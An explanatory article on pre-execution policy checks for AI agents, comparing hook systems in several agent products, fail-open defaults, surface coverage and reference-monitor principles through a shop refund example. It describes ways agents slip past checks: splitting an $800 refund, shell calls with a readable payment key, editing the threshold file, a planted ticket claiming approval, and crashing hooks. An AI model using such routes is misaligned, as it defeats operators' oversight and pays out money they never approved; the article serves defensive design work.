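# Policy checks before an AI agent acts: when they block and when they rely on cooperation

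## What is a pre-execution policy check, and when is it binding?

A pre-execution policy check compares an action that an AI agent proposes with a set of rules, called the policy, before the action takes effect. An agent here is a language model together with software that lets it take actions over several steps, such as querying a database, running a command or paying out money. The check produces a verdict, which in the simplest case either allows the action or blocks it.

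Organisations have long put such checks around ordinary software. Agents add a difficulty, because nobody writes down their steps in advance. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, that the same agent can take different steps on two runs of the same task, so there is no single behaviour to inspect before deployment. Checking each action as it comes up does not require knowing the sequence beforehand.

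A pre-execution policy check is binding when an action cannot run without its approval. If the agent or its software has to request the check and then comply with the result, a refusal is only advisory. The two arrangements are easy to confuse because both can use the same rules and return the same refusal.

### From the model's proposal to its effect

For example, a shop might have a support agent with a file editor and a shell for running operating-system commands. The agent also has a payments tool on a remote server, which it reaches over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The shop requires a person's approval for any refund above $500 and limits each customer to $1,000 in refunds a day.

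A customer complains about a faulty laptop, and the model decides on a refund of $620. The model can only produce text, so it requests the refund with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function issues refunds, and the arguments are the customer number and the amount. No money moves until the harness, the program around the model, reads the request and forwards it over MCP to the payments server. The server then instructs the payment provider, which pays the refund. The harness adds the result to the text the model receives before its next step.

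A check can run at several points along this route. Code in the harness can examine the request before forwarding it, a gateway (a separate service between the harness and the tools) can examine it on the way, and the payments server can examine it on arrival. Kaptein and colleagues regard the choice of layer as an engineering matter, so long as no proposed action executes without evaluation. But the choice of layer affects whether a system meets that condition. The agent's shell may offer another way to reach the payment provider, so a check in the harness's handling of the payments tool could miss refunds that a check at the provider would cover, even if both apply the same rule.

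Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides an example. Its harness can run hooks, which are pieces of code that execute at fixed moments. According to Anthropic, PreToolUse hooks run after the model has created the arguments of a tool call and before the harness processes the call. The documentation traces one proposed command, `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. The harness passes the request to the hook system as structured data. One filter checks whether the tool is "Bash", the shell, and another checks for an `rm` command. Both match, so the harness runs a short script, which finds `rm -rf` and prints the decision "deny". Claude Code then blocks the call, shows the model the reason and continues the session.

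If the model had proposed `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the second filter would not have matched and the script would never have started. If it had proposed a milder deletion, such as `rm file.txt`, the script would have ended without output and the call would have gone through the harness's normal permission procedure. Anthropic notes that a hook can deny a call but does not approve one by ending without output. Tools on MCP servers trigger the same event as built-in tools, so the shop could attach a script to its refund function in the same way.

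### Policy, decision point and enforcement point

The word "check" covers two components besides the policy itself. A decision point compares the proposed action with the policy and returns a verdict. An enforcement point allows or blocks the action based on that verdict. In the deletion example, the script is the decision point and the harness is the enforcement point.

Network engineers made this distinction well before language-model agents existed. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) defined the terms for routers that grant or refuse reservations of network capacity. The enforcement point in the router receives a request and sends a query about it to the decision point, which may be on a distant policy server or in the same machine. When the decision comes back, the enforcement point accepts or denies the request. The framework requires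 this query even when the request carries no policy information, because otherwise a sender could escape control by leaving the information out. Likewise, if a refund call in the shop lacks a customer number, the harness still has to send it for a decision, and the sensible decision is to refuse, since nobody can work out that customer's total for the day.

Yavatkar and colleagues also allowed for "policy ignorant" nodes, which don't support policy control but which capable nodes at the boundary of a network can serve. Many tools that agents use also lack policy control. A payments server that doesn't implement the shop's $500 rule will carry out any well-formed refund request with valid credentials. Something in front of the server has to enforce the rule, and requests that bypass it are not checked.

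*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a current standard, defines the format of the exchange between the two components. A request contains a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. In the laptop example, the subject would be the support agent, the action a refund with the amount as a property, and the resource the customer's account. The response is true or false and may include reasons. If it is false, the action must not go forward. However, the standard uses the term "policy enforcement point" for every client of the interface, including one that only requests a list of the documents a person may open. The decision service cannot make its caller comply, so a component labeled "enforcement point" in an architecture diagram may be a program that continues after receiving "false".

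Most systems for agents use more than two verdicts. The usual ones are to allow the action, to refuse it, to ask a person, and to rewrite the arguments before the action runs. Applied to the shop's two rules, they come out like this:

| Proposed refund | Already refunded to this customer today | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $0 | Allow |
| $620 | $0 | Ask a person |
| $450 | $700 | Refuse, or rewrite to $300 |
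| $620 | $700 | Refuse without asking |

In the last row, both rules apply. Approval would satisfy the $500 rule, but the total would reach $1,320 and the daily limit has no exception, so there is no point in asking a manager. When a check rewrites a request to a lower amount and the tool's result does not state that amount, the model may still tell the customer that $450 is on its way.

Systems differ in how these verdicts affect the rest of the task. Anthropic's Claude Code hooks support all four, and the agent keeps running after a refused call. Kaptein and colleagues use three outcomes: pass, steer and block. Steering includes pausing for human approval or adding a hint to the model's text, while blocking ends the whole task. The two-valued interface of Gazitt and colleagues has no verdict for asking a person, but a refusal can include what is missing. In one of their examples, the interface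 returns "false" with a demand for stronger authentication. A shop's service could likewise return "false" with a note that a manager still has to approve.

The daily limit also requires the check to keep a record. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. Let *s* be the facts that matter to the policy, *t* the proposed tool call and Δ the function that gives those facts as they would be after the call. The monitor suspends the call, computes *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*) and applies the policy to *s′*. If the policy blocks *s′*, the monitor discards it, keeps *s* and sends feedback to the agent. Otherwise the call runs and *s′* becomes the new *s*. In the third row of the table, *s* is $700 and *s′* is $1,150, so the monitor blocks the call and the record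 stays at $700. If the monitor kept *s′* after blocking the call, the customer's allowance would shrink because of a refund they never received.

### Binding and advisory checks

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary from enforced compliance. In voluntary compliance, the agent decides whether to consult the policy component. Enforced compliance builds the component into the architecture so that it evaluates every proposed action before the action executes. They argue that only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees.

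A binding check is one that the action must pass through, so a refusal prevents the action. An advisory check has an effect only if the caller asks for it and follows the verdict. A caller can ask every time and still ignore the verdict. A cooperative caller is a model or program that the operator trusts both to ask for the check and to follow its verdict.

Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool that checks whether a refund is allowed, and tells the agent to use it before every payment. The check is advisory because the payments tool accepts refunds whether or not the agent has run it. This is true even if the check is always correct and runs on a well-guarded machine. If the shop moves the rule into the payments server, so that the server rejects any refund that breaks it, the check becomes binding for refunds through that server.

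A check that runs before an action is binding only if the agent cannot skip it. Kaptein and colleagues come close to treating any check that runs beforehand as binding when they equate evaluation before execution with enforced compliance. Their reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company that Kaptein and Khan list as an affiliation. Agents call its policy engine before each step and wait for a decision. This description fits two designs. If the surrounding framework makes the call in code that the model cannot skip, compliance is enforced within that framework, but if the agent can choose whether to make the call, compliance is voluntary by the paper's own definition.

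#### Instructions in a prompt

The easiest way to impose the $500 rule is to write "never refund more than $500 without approval" in the prompt. A model's output depends on the text it receives, so this instruction makes an unapproved $620 refund less likely. Kaptein and colleagues describe a prompt as shifting the probabilities of the agent's possible courses of action without removing any of them. If the model produces the call anyway, the harness forwards it, because no component checks the call against the instruction.

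The model might produce the call because it misread the instruction, or because someone persuaded it to ignore the instruction. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer service agent that acts on instructions planted in a support ticket it retrieves. In the shop, the ticket could contain the line "a manager has already approved this refund". The model would then receive both the rule and the false statement as text. How often agents comply has to be measured, but if they complied 99 per cent of the time, to use an invented figure, about ten of every thousand refunds that needed approval would be paid without it.

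Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of every session, as "context, not enforced configuration". It advises users to keep the file under 200 lines, because longer files reduce adherence, and warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory rules. It tells administrators to block particular tools, commands or file paths through settings that the client program enforces regardless of what the model decides, and to put reminders about data handling and compliance in the instruction file. An organisation can also install an instruction file that individual users cannot exclude. This ensures that the model receives the instructions, but it may still not follow them.

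Putting the $500 rule in the prompt is still useful, because the agent should then propose fewer refunds that a binding check has to refuse. Kaptein and colleagues recommend keeping prompts as one layer among several for roughly that reason.

#### Logs

A log can record precisely what an agent did, but only after the agent has done it. If an employee finds in the evening that a customer received $1,150, the shop can ask for $150 back, correct the agent's configuration and look for similar cases, but the payment has already gone out. Kaptein and colleagues call this the retrospective mode and classify it as purely detective. They note that it is sometimes the only mode available, for instance when an outside company runs the agent and supplies logs but no way to intercept its actions.

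A check that runs before every action may still only record its verdicts. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that organisations first run a new policy in a mode that logs verdicts without enforcing them. This is a sound way to find out which legitimate refunds a rule would block, but the check does not stop any refunds while it is in this mode.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a specification for binding checks since the early 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the United States Air Force's need to let people with different security clearances share one computer. Anderson's panel was concerned about users with legitimate access who could write programs to subvert the controls from inside. An agent with a shell is in a comparable position, even if it has no hostile aim, because it has legitimate access and can run programs.

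The report's central idea is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be analyzed and tested completely. Later accounts often add that it must be impossible to bypass, and Anderson also called for proof that it "cannot be circumvented". Solko-Breslin and colleagues apply the idea to agents' tool calls, but they assume that the monitor already has these properties. Their attacker can influence the agent's instructions and data but cannot bypass the monitor, disable it or change the policy, so the shop has to put these protections in place itself.

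**Always invoked.** Every refund call must trigger the check, including calls from any helper agent that the main agent starts. Even a $20 refund must be checked, because small refunds count towards the daily total. Anderson held that any programs exempt from the mechanism become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable. This rule would apply to a nightly script that pays out compensation without passing the check. The script's payments would also have to enter the record of what each customer has received.

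A check is binding only if the agent **cannot bypass it**. Suppose the agent can read a file containing the key to the payment provider's interface. It can then send a refund request straight to the provider with a single shell command. A hook that runs on every call to the payments tool would not stop the refund, because the agent never called that tool. Kaptein and colleagues concede that agents that run code can call interfaces directly or start further processes, so the claim that interception is complete depends on an assumption about the environment. They propose addressing this in the infrastructure, by restricting code execution or confining it to a governed environment.

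**The check must be tamper-proof.** If the $500 threshold is in a configuration file that the agent can write to, the agent can use its file editor to change it to $5,000. The running totals and approval records need the same protection, since a forged approval does as much damage as a changed threshold. In the deletion example, Anthropic has the user save the script inside the project directory, where a coding agent normally edits files. The script is tamper-proof only if another control keeps the agent from changing it. A rule on a server that the agent can't write to is easier to protect.

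**The mechanism must be small enough to verify.** The refund policy itself is only a comparison, a sum and another comparison. A tester can try $500.00 and $500.01, a negative amount, a foreign currency, and two simultaneous refunds for the same customer. But the verdict and its execution also depend on the code that parses the request, the record of totals and the part of the harness that carries out a refusal. Anderson applied this test to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. Most of GCOS III ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended, so the operating system itself would have had to serve as the mechanism. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too large to test completely. A large agent harness is open to the same objection, and so is a decision point that uses a second language model to judge whether a refund looks reasonable, which Claude Code's hooks permit. The second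 model may stop many bad refunds, but nobody can test it completely in Anderson's sense.

#### Binding on a particular surface

A surface is a route by which an agent's decision takes effect. The support agent's surfaces include the payments tool, the shell and the file editor. A well-protected hook on the payments tool is binding there, but it cannot stop a shell command that contacts the provider directly. It also cannot stop the agent from using the file editor to add a refund to a file, if a scheduled job pays whatever refunds that file lists. Whether a refund can bypass the check depends on the surface, so calling the check binding is incomplete without naming the surface. How much of an agent's activity a check covers can then be measured.

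In an early case of this kind, Anderson judged that a secure query system could run on a Honeywell 6000-series machine, even though the operating systems of the day could not contain a hostile user who was free to write programs. The query system would have to check every reference to the database, and its users could be allowed only to make queries. He added that everyone who built or maintained the software would need to be trustworthy, since a hidden trap door could switch the checks off. If users gained the ability to write programs, the checks would still work correctly on every query, but the database would no longer be safe. Similarly, the shop's check on its payments tool covers every refund the agent can make if the agent has only that tool, but only one of several routes if the agent also has a shell and a readable key.

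## How does a check inside the agent's software block a tool call?

The shop can put its $500 rule in a hook that the harness runs before every call to the payments tool. Suppose a customer wants $800 back for a broken television and no manager has approved it. Anthropic builds the names of MCP tools from the server and the function, so in Claude Code the refund function might be `mcp__payments__issue_refund`. The shop registers a hook for that name and has it run a short script, shown here in pseudocode:

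```
# runs before each call to mcp__payments__issue_refund
request  = JSON from standard input
amount   = request.tool_input.amount
customer = request.tool_input.customer

if amount or customer is missing:
    write "A refund needs a customer number and an amount." to standard error
    exit with code 2

if amount > 500 and no approval is on file for (customer, amount):
    write "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval." to standard error
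    exit with code 2

exit with code 0        # no objection
```

The $800 refund then goes through these steps:

1. The model produces a call to the refund function with the amount 800.
2. Before executing the call, the harness fires the PreToolUse event and compares the tool's name with the pattern in the hook's configuration. They match.
3. The harness starts the script and passes it the tool name and the arguments.
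4. The script finds an amount above 500 and no approval, writes its reason and exits with code 2.
5. The harness drops the call, so the payments server never receives a request.
6. In place of a result, the model receives an error with the name of the event, the tool, the hook's command and the script's sentence about approval.

The model can now tell the customer that a manager has to approve the refund. Anthropic's *hooks guide* describes the reason as feedback that lets the model adjust its approach, but the model may adjust in a way the shop doesn't want. If it calls the refund tool twice for $400 each instead, this script allows both calls.

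Other products use much the same mechanism. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Docker's agent and Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for running cloud systems, can all run a script before a tool call and treat exit code 2 as a block. In GitHub's Copilot SDK and in OpenClaw, an agent that people can reach through chat services, the hook is a function in the program that returns an object with the verdict. A Copilot SDK hook that returns nothing allows the call.

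### What vendors claim for hooks

Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* quotes Anthropic's definition, in which hooks make certain actions happen "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". Docker's *Hooks* describes hooks as providing "deterministic control" alongside the model's behaviour. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* contrasts an agent guided only by prompt engineering with one whose scripts enforce fixed rules. The harness runs the hook deterministically, but the verdict may still vary if the hook asks a language model to decide, as several of these products permit.

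The same vendors do not present hooks as a security boundary. OpenAI's *Hooks* (May 2026 version) describes the pre-tool hook as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. Anthropic calls the filter that selects shell commands for a hook best-effort and recommends the permission system for a hard allow or deny. Microsoft gives a similar warning about its example script, which looks for `rm -rf` and other dangerous patterns but does not catch the equivalent command `rm -r -f`. Microsoft directs users to its tool access policies and run modes for enforcement that must be reliable.

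These warnings mostly concern shell commands, where the same command can be written in many ways. The refund hook checks a number in a named field, so it is much harder to get around by rephrasing the request.

A hook can also only add text to the conversation. In one of GitHub's examples, a hook allows every database query and adds a reminder to use parameterized queries, a safer way of passing values to a database. The query runs whether or not it is parameterized, so the reminder is only advice, like an instruction in the prompt.

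### Which events can stop an action

All six products have an event just before the tool call, and a refusal there can stop the refund. They also have events at other moments, and at some of those "block" means something different.

Docker lists its `post_tool_use` event as able to block, although it fires after the tool has completed. In Azure SRE Agent, a block at the equivalent event replaces the tool's result with the hook's reason. If the tool had issued an $800 refund, the money would already have gone out, but the model would receive only a refusal and might try again. Microsoft recommends the event for auditing, not prevention. Azure SRE Agent's Stop event fires when the agent is about to give its final answer, and a rejection there makes the agent continue working.

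OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* describes a hook that can keep a message out of the stored transcript but does not stop the tool from running.

Hedera's *Agent Hooks and Policies* covers a kit for agents that make transactions on the Hedera ledger. The kit's hooks can run before the tool starts, after it cleans up its parameters, after it builds a transaction, and after it signs and submits that transaction. A policy that runs after the tool builds the transaction but before it submits it can examine the finished transaction instead of the model's description of it, and block it by raising an error.

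### Hooks, permission rules and human approval

Most of these products also have permission rules, which allow or refuse classes of tool calls without running a script, and a prompt for a person to approve or refuse a call. The order in which hooks, rules and prompts apply determines whether a hook runs and whether another layer can overrule it.

| Product | Order before the tool runs | Effect of "allow" from a pre-tool hook |
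|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Pre-tool hooks, permission rules and mode, permission-request hooks, person | Skips the prompt, except for MCP tools whose server requires a person |
| Codex | Pre-tool hooks, test whether approval is needed, permission-request hooks, reviewer or person | The call goes on to the approval test |
| Copilot SDK | Pre-tool hook, then a person if the hook returns "ask" | The tool runs |
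| Azure SRE Agent | System hooks, agent hooks, user-global hooks, tool access policies, default approval | Skips the access policies and default approval |
| Docker's agent | Input changes, guards, permission rules and safety mode, ordinary pre-tool hooks, permission-request hooks, person | None for a guard: rules and safety mode still apply |
| OpenClaw | Trusted policies, then ordinary hooks by priority, with sandbox and approval rules still in force | None: a hook cannot grant past other policies |

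Crosley reports that in Claude Code, a hook's refusal blocks a tool call even in the mode that bypasses permission checks, because pre-tool hooks run first. When several hooks disagree, the strictest decision applies.

Docker's agent, however, runs its ordinary `pre_tool_use` hooks, which help with approval, only when the safety mode would ask someone. Calls that the agent approves automatically skip them. If the shop put its $500 rule in such a hook and ran the agent overnight in autonomous mode, the $800 refund would go out unchecked. Docker's sample script against dangerous shell commands uses this event, so as configured it has no effect on automatically approved calls. For mandatory checks, Docker provides a separate event, `tool_guard`. A guard that returns "ask" forces a fresh approval even in autonomous mode, and the agent refuses the call if the session has nobody to ask. Older configurations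 can get a similar effect by marking a `pre_tool_use` entry to run before automatic approval.

Azure SRE Agent has the opposite danger, because a hook can remove protection. An explicit "allow" from a user's hook overrides the tool access policies, including a global ban. GitHub's example logging hook returns "allow" for every call. A hook that did the same in Azure would override the access policies for every tool it matched. Microsoft records each override in an audit log and advises operators to let only trusted administrators write hooks.

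Azure runs its hooks in order, and the first one that returns "deny" or "ask" ends the chain. If an agent-level hook returns "ask" for the $800 refund and an employee approves it, a user-global hook that would have denied the refund never runs. Microsoft therefore advises against using a user-global hook as the final safeguard.

*Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) shows a Codex request going on to an automatic reviewer and the user even after a permission-request hook has allowed it. But according to OpenAI's account from the following month, an "allow" from that hook lets the request proceed without a prompt. A shop that depends on the prompt should test its own version of Codex. As of May 2026, Codex also did not support "ask" from a pre-tool hook. It marked the hook run as failed, reported the error and continued the tool call. A refund hook written for Claude Code, where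 "ask" brings up a prompt, could therefore let the $800 refund through in Codex.

In OpenClaw, once a hook has requested a person's approval, other hooks can still block the call but can no longer change its parameters. If a manager approves $800, for example, no hook can then change the amount to $8,000. If nobody answers the request, OpenClaw denies the call.

### Do subagents inherit the hooks?

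The $500 rule also has to cover refunds from subagents. These are helper agents that a main agent starts to do part of a task, and each runs in its own loop.

In Claude Code, hooks defined in settings files, organisation-wide policy or plugins run on a subagent's tool calls as well as the main agent's, and the hook's input identifies the subagent. Some background subagents cannot show a permission prompt, so Claude Code denies their calls that need permission unless a hook allows them.

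In Azure SRE Agent, child agents inherit only some hooks. A hook attached to the main agent fires when that agent launches a child, but the child does not inherit it. If the $500 rule is attached this way, a child with the payments tool can pay out $800 without triggering it. To cover the child, the shop would have to install the hook for all agents or attach it to the child directly. A child also cannot pause for a person, so an "ask" result before a tool call blocks the call.

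Docker attaches hooks to individual agents in a configuration file. Hooks in the user's global settings apply to every agent that user runs, and no individual agent can suppress them. In OpenClaw, which agents a hook restricts largely depends on how the operator writes it. The example policy in its documentation first compares the agent's identifier with one fixed name and returns no decision for any other, so it doesn't restrict a helper that runs under a different identifier.

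Codex can run a hook when a subagent starts. As of May 2026, this hook could add text to the subagent's context but could not prevent the subagent from starting.

### When the hook itself fails

A check's script can crash, hang or print output the harness cannot parse. The check fails open if the action then goes ahead, and fails closed if the harness blocks the action.

| Product | Pre-tool hook crashes or times out | Harness cannot parse the verdict | Default time limit |
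|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Call continues, unless the hook's `onFailure` setting is "block" | Same | 600 seconds |
| Azure SRE Agent | Call continues, unless the hook's `failMode` setting is "block" | A hook that uses a language model allows the call | 30 seconds |
| Docker's agent | Call blocked | Call blocked | 60 seconds |

By default, Claude Code does not block a tool call when a hook exits with code 1 and prints no valid verdict, so the call continues to the normal permission rules. Many programmers would not expect this, because failing programs exit with code 1 by Unix convention. The call also continues if the script's path is mistyped, because the script never starts, or if the user's shell prints a greeting before the verdict, because the harness then doesn't recognise the output as structured data. The user gets an error notice when a hook crashes or cannot start, but nobody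 is there to read it when an agent runs overnight. Anthropic added the `onFailure` setting for such cases. It applies to scripts and web requests, and has no effect on hooks that run in the background.

Background hooks cannot block a tool call because the agent continues without waiting for them to finish. Vaughan (2026), in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*, reports that Codex added them in August 2026 and that they work on the pre-tool event. They suit logging, but a refund might already have gone through by the time a background hook rejected it.

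Microsoft warns that because its default is to allow the call, "a hook crash silently removes the guardrail", and it recommends `failMode: block` for hooks that matter to security. Hooks that use a language model must answer with a field named `ok`. Even with `failMode: block`, if the model answers `{"decision": "block"}` instead, the harness treats the answer as malformed and allows the action.

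Docker designed its guards to fail closed, so they block on any failure, whatever the hook's own error setting. But other programs can install Docker hooks by placing configuration files in a special directory, and if a file there is malformed, the agent logs a warning and skips it. A guard defined in that file would never load, so it could not block anything.

Neither GitHub's pre-tool hook reference nor OpenClaw's tool policy reference specifies what happens when a hook crashes. An operator can find out by making the hook crash in a test environment and requesting a refund that the hook should block.

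Suppose the shop pays ten refunds an hour, one of them above $500, and the hook is broken for two hours. If the hook fails open, about two refunds go out without the approval they needed. If it fails closed, about twenty refunds wait, including eighteen that didn't need approval. Failing open may be tolerable when the shop can claim the money back. Failing closed makes more sense for deleting a database, because a delay does much less harm than an unapproved deletion.

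An attacker who can make the script crash, perhaps with an unusually long argument, can do so on exactly the refund that the check should have stopped, so failing open is unsafe even if accidental crashes are rare. If the check fails closed, the same attack holds up refunds but pays nothing out.

### Tools that a hook misses

A working hook has no effect on a tool call that does not trigger it. The harness usually raises no error in that case, because it treats the call as normal.

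The most common reason a hook fails to run is probably that its pattern doesn't match the tool's name. In Claude Code, the pattern `mcp__payments` matches no tool because the harness compares it with the full name. Matching every tool on the server requires `mcp__payments__.*`. If the shop later installs the server through a plugin called "shop", the refund function's name becomes `mcp__plugin_shop_payments__issue_refund`, and a hook written for the old name stops running. On Windows machines without a Unix-style shell, Claude Code offers PowerShell instead of Bash, so a hook that matches only "Bash" never runs there.

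Products also differ in how they treat a hook without a pattern. Claude Code and Codex apply it to every tool. In Azure SRE Agent, a pre-tool hook without a pattern passes validation but never fires.

A tool may also be exempt from the layer that contains the rule. GitHub lets developers mark their own tools with `skipPermission: true` so the agent can use them without permission prompts. If the shop had put its $500 rule in the code that answers those prompts, marking the refund tool this way would disable the rule. GitHub intends the setting for tools whose inputs the application already constrains, and recommends the pre-tool hook for checks on individual calls. Similarly, calls that need no permission do not trigger permission-request hooks in Claude Code and Codex.

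In Hedera's kit, only tools built on a class called `ToolV2` support hooks and policies. For example, one of the kit's ready-made policies caps the number of recipients in a transfer, but it has no effect on a custom transfer tool that implements the basic `Tool` interface, even if the operator lists that tool by name.

Codex had gaps of this kind in May 2026. Its pre-tool hooks could intercept simple shell commands, file edits and MCP calls, but they missed web searches and some commands that went through a newer shell mechanism. serpro69's *codex hook enforcement gap* is a decision record from a software project that had a list of files agents must not read. The project's Claude Code hooks covered the file-reading tool, but no hook could intercept that tool in Codex, and the project decided to accept the gap.

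A check can also stop working after someone edits it. Codex requires the user to review each hook before it runs, unless an administrator manages the hook centrally. If a hook's definition changes, Codex skips the hook until someone reviews it again. This protects users from hooks that a downloaded project might include, but even an edit meant to tighten a rule can suspend the rule until the review. Codex prints a warning at startup when hooks await review.

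### Aegis: one check for many frameworks

An organisation that runs agents on several frameworks would have to rewrite its rule for each hook system and learn that system's peculiarities. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that avoids this by modifying the client libraries that programs use to call a language model. A developer switches it on with one line of code. When a model's response contains a tool call, the modified library suspends execution and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server, which returns "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call waits up to five minutes for a person to decide, while the agent does nothing else. The software supports 14 frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go.

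The server checks a call in three stages. It first extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and treats the call as suspicious if it has to cut anything off. It then compares the text with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as database commands hidden in a query. Finally, it applies the operator's policies, each written as a JSON Schema, a standard way of describing which data are valid. The attack patterns would not match a request for an $800 refund, because it is ordinary text. To block it, the shop would need a policy that caps the amount at $500.

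Yuan and colleagues tested the system in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 selected attacks | All blocked |
| 500 legitimate tool calls | 6 wrongly flagged (1.2 per cent) |
| 1,000 calls on a local installation | 8.3 milliseconds median delay; 99 per cent under about 23 milliseconds |

The delay is negligible compared with a model's response time, which the paper gives as one to thirty seconds. A server in another data centre would add network time that a local test does not include.

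The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks came from documented techniques and the patterns target the same families. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that new variants may get through. They suggest exceptions for particular tools to reduce false alarms, though each exception also makes an attack slightly easier. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. An agent that seldom queries a database might see almost no false alarms, while one that writes reports from a database could trigger them constantly.

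Aegis depends less on any one product's event names and approval modes. However, its threat model excludes calls made outside the modified client library, despite the paper's subtitle, "No Tool Call Left Unchecked". Aegis can examine a shell command that the model proposes, but it does not intercept requests from the program that the command starts.

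## Which of an agent's actions reach the check?

A check can stop an action only if the action passes through the place where the check runs. The shop could put its $500 rule inside the harness, at a gateway or in the operating system, and the same rule would cover different refunds in each place. *Metis* (2026), which describes a control layer for software agents, concludes that a check should come with a statement of which routes it covers, because tools that go through different checks can have the same effect.

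### One refund, three positions

Any check inside the harness, like the hook script, receives the call's arguments and session details, so it can apply the $500 rule to the $620 laptop refund. *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's actions into transactions, intercepts calls at this point because the tool's name, arguments and destination are already available and nothing outside the harness has changed yet.

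However, a check there can examine only the request and, like Aegis, misses network requests made by any script the agent starts. Cordon rejects calls whose effects cannot be described, or records them as violations.

A call can also change after the harness has approved it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes the route from harness to tool as a series of hops. At each hop, one program writes out the call and the next parses it, and the two may interpret the text differently. If the result contains no error message, the agent has no sign that the call changed. The paper proposes a program called INTACT, which refuses any call it cannot deliver exactly as written.

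A gateway between the harness and the tool servers can also apply the rule, because it can read the body of the refund request. But it misses requests that don't pass through it. If the harness runs the payments server as a program on the same machine and communicates with it directly, the refund request between them never crosses the network. A script that contacts the payment provider directly also bypasses the gateway.

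The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs need to make system calls to the kernel to open files, start other programs or make network connections. A check in the kernel can therefore cover scripts and helper programs as well as the harness. For the refund, though, the kernel has access to little more than the fact that a process is connecting to a network address, because the content is usually encrypted. A check there cannot distinguish a $620 refund from a $20 one. It can block all connections to the payment provider, but that would stop the small refunds too.

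Claude Code uses two of these positions. Its sandbox, which is off by default, uses the operating system to restrict shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, the built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead. The University of Vermont warns its users that both routes reach the same files, so a control on one does not automatically cover the other. If the payment key is in a file, the shop has to restrict both routes to it. The sandbox's network proxy allows or blocks connections by hostname and, according to Anthropic, does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it could block the payment provider but could not apply a $500 limit.

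### The 15 action paths in guardscope

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, set out to measure these differences. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight designs for placing a check. For each pair, they worked out what should happen to the action:

- It is "checked" if it crosses an enforcement point.
- It is "bypassed" if it crosses neither an enforcement point nor any other barrier.
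- It is "prevented" if a barrier outside the policy, such as a network filter, stops it.

For some pairs, the outcome depends on how the operator has connected the system's components. An action counts as checked even if the check allows it or judges it incorrectly. For example, if someone has set the shop's limit to $5,000 by mistake, a gateway that approves the $620 refund has still checked it.

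One of the eight designs is a baseline with no check. Three use gateways: a plain gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the same gateway with all direct network traffic blocked, and a version that also routes local tool servers through the gateway. Three more put the check in the harness: a permission system alone, a permission system with a gateway in front of the tool servers, and a policy engine inside the harness process. The last design puts the check in the kernel.

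This table gives the derived outcomes for four of the designs:

| Path | Plain gateway | All tool servers through gateway, direct traffic blocked | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that changes only the harness's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| File or network operation by the harness process | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program that a tool call starts | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
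| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request through a local relay | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server over pipes | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server by other means | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool server call from inside another tool | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
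| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job for a scheduler or background service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Program that outlives its tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Effect of model output without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
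| Request from a tool server to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| **Paths checked unconditionally** | **1** | **3** | **5** | **13** |

The kernel has by far the widest coverage and the least detail. It can supply file paths, network addresses and process history, but not which tool or session caused an operation. Its records also include programs unrelated to the agent. A gateway can read each request in full, but only a few routes pass through it.

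These counts weight every path equally, but a plain gateway's score of one out of 15 is enough for an agent whose only tool is a payments server reached over HTTP. Even the kernel's coverage is conditional for the file of pending refunds that a scheduled job pays out, because the agent did not start the program that sends the money.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that adding a gateway to a harness check provides more detail but no more coverage. This is true of the unconditional entries in their table, because the harness already covers every tool server call that the gateway would, but it is less clear for the conditional ones. The table shows that a plain gateway can catch a call from one tool to another tool's server if the call goes through the gateway. Yet it marks the combination of harness permissions and a gateway as bypassed on the same path. Adding harness permissions does not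 disable the gateway, so the combination should do at least as well as the gateway alone.

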